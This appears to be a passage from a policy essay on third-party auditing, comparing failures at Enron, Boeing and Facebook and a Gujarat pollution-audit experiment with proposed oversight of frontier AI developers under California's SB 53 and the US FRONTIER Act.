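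Fees do not explain everything, because Enron also hid a side agreement about one partnership from its auditors. But Andersen knew about Bass's objections. After the collapse, Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had all but disappeared. In 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which among other things bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit.

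### The regulator hands the checking to the company

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new airliners, has too few engineers to check every part, so the law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to do much of the work. These employees know the aircraft well, but the manufacturer pays and promotes them. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees, supervised by an FAA office of roughly 45 people. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX.

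One new feature was MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilot's command. Boeing first let it move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and allowed the software to act at lower speeds. The FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not know about the change and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and false readings set it off before both of the 737 MAX's fatal crashes.

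Boeing had some warning that employees who did its delegated checks were under pressure. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of those who responded said the pressure was undue, according to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee. The survey does not prove that pressure caused the errors in MCAS, but employees under pressure are less likely to raise a problem that could delay the aircraft.

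Delegation was one failure, and the FAA's response to the first crash, in October 2018, was another. After that crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency had already sent pilots emergency instructions. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and the second crash followed in March 2019.

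The FAA then grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. A 2020 law requires the agency to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and forbids company managers to interfere with their work. Boeing's staff still do much of the certification.

### Reports arrive and nobody acts

In 2011, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Facebook of telling users that their information would stay private and then sharing it. The settlement that the FTC (2012) approved the following year required Facebook to run a privacy programme for 20 years and obtain an independent audit of it every two years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to do the audits.

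For the first audit, PwC spent fifteen weeks at Facebook's headquarters and held more than 65 meetings, according to a company letter in records that EPIC (2013), a privacy group, obtained from the FTC. But what PwC had to test matters more than how long it spent there. *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) explains that these reports were attestations, which rely on the company's own assertions. The company also sets the standard in such an assessment, according to IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy?* PwC could therefore confirm that Facebook's controls worked as Facebook had described them without deciding whether they were strong enough.

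In April 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with reasonable assurance", as quoted by CPO Magazine. The report covered the two years to February 2017, during which Facebook learned that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later estimated that the leak affected up to 87 million people.

The FTC received PwC's reports but took no public action until March 2018, when newspapers revealed the scale of the leak. A favourable report gave its staff little basis for penalising Facebook, but they could have asked how PwC had reached a favourable opinion even though the *Guardian* had reported the first signs of the leak in December 2015.

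The FTC (2019) later fined Facebook $5 billion for violating the 2012 order. A new order created a privacy committee of independent directors and made Mark Zuckerberg personally certify compliance. It also required the assessor to gather its own evidence, and it let the FTC approve or remove the assessor. When the FTC proposed tighter restrictions on the company in 2023, it cited gaps that the new assessor had found. A report under stricter rules thus gave officials something to act on, which suggests that PwC's reports were of little use partly because of the rules they followed.

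### Which mechanisms are visible in frontier AI?

| Mechanism | Visible by December 2026 | Still only feared |
|---|---|---|
| The company decides whether the rule applies | OpenAI writes and applies its own Critical threshold; developers judge whether an incident meets California's definition | A developer knowingly misclassifies a model or incident to avoid a duty |
| Vague criteria and a negotiated scope | Outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards | A developer passes a full audit because nobody defined failure |
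| The auditor depends on the client | Anthropic pays Accenture, which also sells services built on Claude | An assessor softens a finding, or loses a contract for refusing to |
| The regulator hands the checking to the company | State officials rely on developers' own risk assessments | A developer's staff certify a model on a regulator's behalf |
| Reports arrive and nobody acts | OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about monitoring | Officials ignore an alarming filing |

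The best-supported explanation is that developers can negotiate the scope of these controls. Brundage and colleagues found that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use their private information, and several developers have since kept the right to redact what assessors write. The White House accord may add to the problem, since its signatories will write the standards for their own audits.

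California's incident law has also produced something very close to null compliance. Reports are confidential and each developer first judges its own case, so the lack of a public report could mean that nothing reportable happened, that the developer reported an incident confidentially, or that it broke the law by not reporting one. This ambiguity is a fault in the rule and does not prove bad faith. Developers sometimes choose the less convenient answer. OpenAI rated Astra Critical when it could have argued for High, and Anthropic accepted that it had reached its own threshold for AI-accelerated research.

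Nobody has documented an AI auditor failing the way Arthur Andersen did at Enron. METR takes no money from developers and publicly disagreed with Anthropic while working inside the company, which is evidence that it has kept its independence. Accenture's position is closer to Andersen's, but nothing so far indicates that it has softened a finding.

No AI regulator has delegated its legal authority to a company as the FAA did to Boeing, but President Trump's case for letting AI companies police themselves could support such a step. The EU's self-assessment of high-risk systems differs from Boeing's arrangement because providers will act in their own name, not the regulator's.

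The documented cases of unread reports occurred inside companies. Outsiders can't yet judge how officials handle AI filings, because most are secret.

### What weak audits make possible

Some of these controls failed at the time but proved useful to others later. The Comptroller's staff could find 17 possible violations in New York only because employers had published their audits and researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had collected them. In Europe, X has replaced FTI, but the firm's findings about X remain on record, and European Commission officials can still use them. The Commission expects audits under the Digital Services Act to inform its supervision.

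Weak audits also give people a common basis for comparison. Before Local Law 144, few employers published an impact ratio for their hiring software. Now researchers can compare hundreds of these ratios and argue about what the ratios leave out. The Digital Services Act audits let KPMG compare services duty by duty from one year to the next, so officials can see which duties companies fail most often and which ones auditors avoid judging.

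Legal exposure may be the most valuable result of these controls. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can seek penalties from one that breaks an existing order. The 2012 settlement therefore made the $5 billion penalty possible, even though PwC had reported nothing seriously wrong. Something similar may be happening in AI, since the California attorney general's deception claim against OpenAI depends on the company's public descriptions of its safety practices.

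The same exposure gives companies a reason to disclose less, as the unpublished audits in New York show. A favourable report can also do harm by reassuring people who would otherwise have kept asking questions. Enforcement that relies on old records is slow. Six years passed between PwC's first report on Facebook and the $5 billion penalty, while OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first public warning about the model.

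## What keeps these controls effective?

The best evidence on how to keep audits from becoming a formality comes from factories in Gujarat, India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly selected about half of 473 industrial plants and changed how the plants' auditors were assigned and paid. Auditors on the new terms filed far fewer false reports, and the plants they audited polluted less.

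### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court has required plants with high pollution potential to send the state regulator a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The written safeguards were strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed an inaccurate report could lose its certificate.

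Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. The average plant on the old terms paid about $480, but three visits and the laboratory work cost roughly $800 at a typical textile plant. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

The researchers made three changes in the first year. They assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants couldn't choose lenient auditors or dismiss strict ones. They paid every auditor a flat $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. They also sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, they used these repeat readings to tie pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter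 $700.

The researchers also back-checked some of the other plants late in the second year to measure false reporting under the old terms. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported 7% of readings for soot and dust from boilers as above the limit, while the back-checks found 59% above it. Some 73% of the auditors' dust readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks.

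The new terms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both the old and new terms at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from attracting better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants on the new terms. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28%. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when readings were just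 over the limit.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that it helped, but they did not randomise its timing. The new terms also did nothing about plants that stayed out of the system. About 30% of plants in both groups filed no audit, often claiming that the rule did not apply to them.

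Gujarat adopted the main reforms across the state in 2015, with software that assigns auditors at random. 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study, attributes the adoption partly to unusual local conditions, including court supervision, public anger about pollution, and agreement even among the plants and auditors that the old system had failed.

### How much of this would work for AI?

Frontier developers also choose their assessors and usually negotiate the terms, so the conflict of interest is similar. A central pool, which Anthropic has said it would prefer, would remove the financial conflict. But assessors would still depend on developers for access unless the law guaranteed it.

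Random assignment is harder for AI because only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model, and some of them have commercial ties to a developer. In the first year of the experiment, by contrast, 42 firms were auditing plants in the sample. Choosing at random among three or four organisations would still stop a developer from rewarding leniency, but it might pick a team without the right skills. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and that would suit AI. For example, a public body could randomly select the lead auditor for a three-year term and let that auditor hire specialists.

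Back-checks work best when a second team can measure the same thing. The team can repeat a capability test if the developer has kept the exact model version, the software around it and the settings. It can also check the log to confirm that staff reviewed an alert. A back-check cannot settle whether safeguards are "sufficient", because two honest teams may disagree.

The small number of AI audits also weakens a random check. If inspectors check each report with a probability of 20%, the chance that they check at least one of *k* false reports is

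1 − 0.8ᵏ.

An auditor who falsified 15 readings would face a 96% chance that at least one would be checked, while an AI auditor who softened two reports in a year would face only a 36% chance. Because there are so few AI developers, a second team could instead repeat part of every audit.

The effect on pollution also depended on a regulator willing to shut plants down. More accurate AI audits might change little if developers expect no consequences for a bad result.

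### Remedies for other failures

**Inspecting the auditors.** Readers of an audit opinion usually cannot tell whether the auditor did the work. After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit corporation that decides who may audit listed American companies, inspects the auditors' work and can fine them. It inspects the largest audit firms every year.

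The board's inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. Inspectors select many audits for their apparent risk, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but two decades of inspections had not solved the problem.

There is better evidence that inspection changes auditors' behaviour. Some foreign governments refused to admit the American inspectors, so the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could compare auditors who were open to inspection with auditors who were not. In a 2016 study, he found that those open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls.

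California has taken a first step towards something similar for AI. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A register lists auditors, but officials would still need to re-examine individual audits to learn whether they were done well.

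**Rotation** is meant to stop an auditor from growing too close to a client. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation of audit firms in 2002, but Congress required only that the lead partner change every five years. Gujarat's old three-year limit on auditors did not prevent widespread false reporting. Rotation can make matters worse if the client picks the successor, as the social network X did when it replaced a critical auditor with one that withheld judgement. An AI developer could change the lead auditor regularly but keep the rest of the team to preserve their knowledge of its systems.

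The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also put a committee of independent directors in charge of appointing, paying and overseeing a listed company's auditor, so the managers who prepared the accounts cannot dismiss the auditor. At an AI developer, the board's safety committee could sign the auditor's contract and receive each draft report at the same time as managers. This works only if directors read the drafts and act on them, since Enron had an audit committee and still misreported its accounts.

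With publication rights, an assessor can release findings that would otherwise stay inside the company. The usual compromise lets the developer remove secrets first, but the developer then decides what counts as secret. An official or a second assessor who can read the full text could settle disputes about those redactions.

**Limits set before testing** make it harder to explain away a bad result. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found evidence for this in large American trials of heart disease treatments. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on the main measure, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that measure in advance. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop. An AI developer could similarly give its auditor a dated copy of the thresholds and tests before the first run.

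Requiring a recorded decision before any release prevents managers from bypassing the board, the way Microsoft's engineers bypassed a joint safety board when they tested GPT-4 in India. The rule should cover wide internal use as well as public release. An auditor can easily check compliance by comparing the list of models running on the company's servers with the list of recorded approvals. Any running model without a recorded approval is a breach.

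Audit findings need deadlines, because a company can accept every recommendation and carry out none of them. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, gives the software's maker 90 days to repair a flaw, then publishes the details. By early 2020, it reported that makers had met the deadline for 97.7% of the flaws. Publishing an unrepaired flaw in an AI model's safeguards could help attackers, so a better consequence for a missed deadline might be to restrict the model automatically until an auditor has tested the repair.

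### Whistleblowers and penalties

Staff often know about a problem before an auditor does. California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is either a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

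Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting problems, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. The law therefore gives boards a way to learn about problems without relying entirely on the chief executive to tell them.

However, SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a fault may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mostly protects reports of illegal conduct. The danger reported must also come from a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. It is debatable whether the warnings that OpenAI's executives dismissed before the Hugging Face break-in would have met that test. SB 53 also does not protect someone who goes to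 a journalist.

The evidence from Gujarat suggests that penalties should rise with the seriousness of the breach and that companies should expect officials to impose them. SB 53's maximum fine hardly matters to a developer that spends billions on computing. The power to restrict a model is a stronger threat, because the developer loses sales every day the model is offline.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill, is the most detailed proposal to give audits legal force. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) traces its text to a broader bill, the Great American AI Act.

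The bill would place developers of frontier models in tiers according to their revenue and spending on AI over the previous three years.

| Developer | Over three years | Main outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | None; must publish a report with each model and report incidents |
| Large frontier | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
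| Very large frontier | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | The yearly audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The licensed verifier would judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards were good enough, a judgment that California's law leaves to the developer. The verifier would examine internal use as well as public releases and report at least every six months. It would send each report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so managers could not negotiate the wording before officials saw it.

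A developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it had done or intended to do about the findings. The verifier would then have seven days to judge whether that was enough, and officials would receive its opinion within 30 days of the original report. The bill sets no deadline for completing the fixes. Officials could set one by regulation, or order an extra assessment to see whether the developer had done what it promised.

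Officials could also order an assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which is close to a back-check. But the developer would still choose and pay its verifier, so the bill leaves out the other two parts of the Gujarat reform. The main safeguard is that officials would have to revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act. Under Gujarat's old system, the threat of losing their certificates did not stop auditors from being dishonest.

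The verifier's standard is also loose, because safeguards would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A developer could justify a large risk by promising a cure for cancer, and two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Much would depend on the minimum requirements the Commerce Department wrote.

The bill's incident reporting rules are stricter than those in the state laws. A developer would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt, within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. New York also sets a 72-hour deadline, but the period starts later. The Hugging Face break-in would very probably have been reportable under the bill.

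The secretary of commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and be renewable, and the company could challenge it in court. Breaking an order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day and, if the breach was wilful, up to ten years in prison. Officials could not use any other federal power, including export controls, to stop a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. In all other cases, a developer could release a model without permission.

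The bill does not require board approval and has no section on whistleblowers. It would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Lawyers could argue over whether "new" covers the laws already in force in California, New York and Illinois. SB 53's protection for whistleblowers might survive, because the bill restricts rules about what developers disclose, not what employees do. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue under the federal law.

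### The Senate, the industry and California

On 29 September 2026, the day the White House accord was signed, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, a bill for mandatory reviews. Senator Ted Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). A single objection defeats such a request, so the outcome does not show whether a majority would have supported the bill. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked a second AI safety bill in the same way that month.

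A separate group of senators had been negotiating a bipartisan bill. Stan (2026) writes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would give AI companies a duty of care, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. This blocking power would bring the United States closer to licensing than the FRONTIER Act would, depending on how often officials could use it. By the end of September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

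Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning their own standards body, without government oversight. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Auditors have no settled criteria, so common standards would help, and engineers at these companies know the technology better than most officials do. But the companies would write the rules for their own audits, and a developer that disliked a standard could presumably leave.

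In accounting, a private body has more authority. The Financial Accounting Standards Board writes American accounting rules, which the Securities and Exchange Commission recognises as binding on listed companies. The Commission can also overrule the board. Since 2002, compulsory fees on listed companies have paid for most of the board's work, so it does not rely on donations from the firms that use its rules.

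The three AI companies may also need a law to protect them from antitrust claims. Lau and colleagues report that, after several developers endorsed slower AI development in September, four chatbot subscribers filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company of illegally coordinating the slowdown. A private agreement not to release models above some threshold could attract a similar lawsuit.

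The Carnegie Endowment's proposals for California build on an existing law, SB 53, which Ziosi and her co-authors treat as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules. They want the state to strengthen evaluators, make sure officials learn enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also single out early choices that could shape the system for years, such as which companies it covers, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials sort incident reports by urgency.

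This approach avoids making a poor standard permanent in law, but it depends on the evidence being reported. State officials say California's definition of an incident left out even the Hugging Face break-in, so changing that definition would probably help the Carnegie plan more than any improvement to the filing process.

### Cost, delay and secrecy

Opponents of compulsory audits argue that they would burden companies for little benefit. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, but they consider these figures far from definitive. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI. The tiers in the FRONTIER Act would spare smaller developers most of the expense, and the largest ones can easily afford it. Very cheap audits may be a bigger worry than expensive ones, since the low prices in Gujarat were a sign that auditors were skipping the work.

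Audits could also delay useful models, including ones that help defenders repair software. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this because a release would not have to wait for a report, but officials could therefore learn of a problem too late. If a verifier concluded that a new model had invalidated its last favourable finding, it would have seven days to report this. The developer would then have another 21 days to send officials its response and the verifier's opinion of that response. The total of 28 days is one more than OpenAI took to go from its first public warning about Astra to the model's release. Officials would have the verifier's report after the first week, though, and could then consider an emergency order.

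Trade secrets are a more serious concern, because an auditor with full access could leak a method worth billions. The FRONTIER Act would let developers require auditors to work on the developer's premises and keep what they learn confidential. The public would get a redacted report with an explanation of each kind of redaction. Officials could read the full version, and if an official thought a redaction went too far, the Commerce Department would have 30 days to rule on it. The reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. These rules would protect secrets reasonably well, but the Act would also allow limits on note-taking during the yearly compliance audit, which could make it hard for an auditor to support a critical finding later.

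### Capture and scarce expertise

A regulator or auditor may come to share the outlook of the industry it oversees, usually because both draw on the same small group of experts. For example, since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI, and another writer has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. These moves don't suggest that their advice was biased, and the state office needs people who understand the subject. But an official who hopes to work for a developer later may hesitate to antagonise it.

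Waiting periods before officials can move to jobs in the AI industry would help, though they also make public jobs less attractive. Having several enforcers would help too. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that had won over the Commerce Department would still have to worry about the US attorney general and any state attorney general who had chosen to receive its reports. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the licensed verifiers were independent of the AI industry.

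The bill would make verifiers immune from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. That might encourage them to give clear opinions where the auditors of European platforms gave none. But immunity would also give them less reason to be careful, so inspecting their work would matter more.

The shortage of experts is harder to solve. A law that required immediate audits of every developer would probably produce superficial audits. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after the government had licensed the first one with room for a client. If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027 and the department took the full 180 days to write its rules, the requirement would take effect in the middle of 2028 at the earliest, a year and a half later, which is a long time at the current pace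 of AI development.

Some checks could start while specialist audit firms are still hiring and training staff. In Gujarat, engineering colleges that already measured pollution did the back-checks. University laboratories and government institutes could likewise repeat selected tests on frontier models.

### Signs an outsider can check

Someone without access to a developer's records can still look for evidence that its controls affect its decisions.

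| Sign | Where to look | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The company has refused or delayed releases | Court testimony, announcements, published decisions | Managers may call an ordinary technical delay a safety decision |
| It closes audit findings on time | A dated list of findings, with the auditor's retest of each repair | The company may close a finding after writing a plan and before doing the work |
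| It does not loosen limits after seeing results | Old and new versions of its safety framework, compared with the dates of its tests | A new limit may reflect a better test |
| Assessors publish reports unedited | The assessor's own account of what the company changed or removed | An assessor may soften a draft before the company sees it |

The record on refusals is encouraging at OpenAI, which cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and whose board committee formally asked for two other delays. A developer with no refusals is harder to judge. If a committee turned down a quarter of all models, it would still approve ten in a row about 6% of the time:

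0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056.

Ten approvals are therefore only moderate evidence of a rubber stamp, and the reasons recorded for each one would reveal more than the count.

Limits are easier to check because anyone can save a copy of a published framework. When OpenAI changed its biological tests before releasing Astra, it also published scores on two of the old tests, so readers could see that the model's result did not depend on the change. If a developer changes a limit and withholds the result under the old one, readers have good reason to be suspicious.

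Another warning sign may be a developer's published scores repeatedly falling just short of the thresholds that would require stronger safeguards. In Gujarat, the auditors' false readings clustered just below the legal limit, where they looked compliant without attracting attention. Outsiders who see a similar pattern in a developer's scores should ask for an independent team to repeat the tests.
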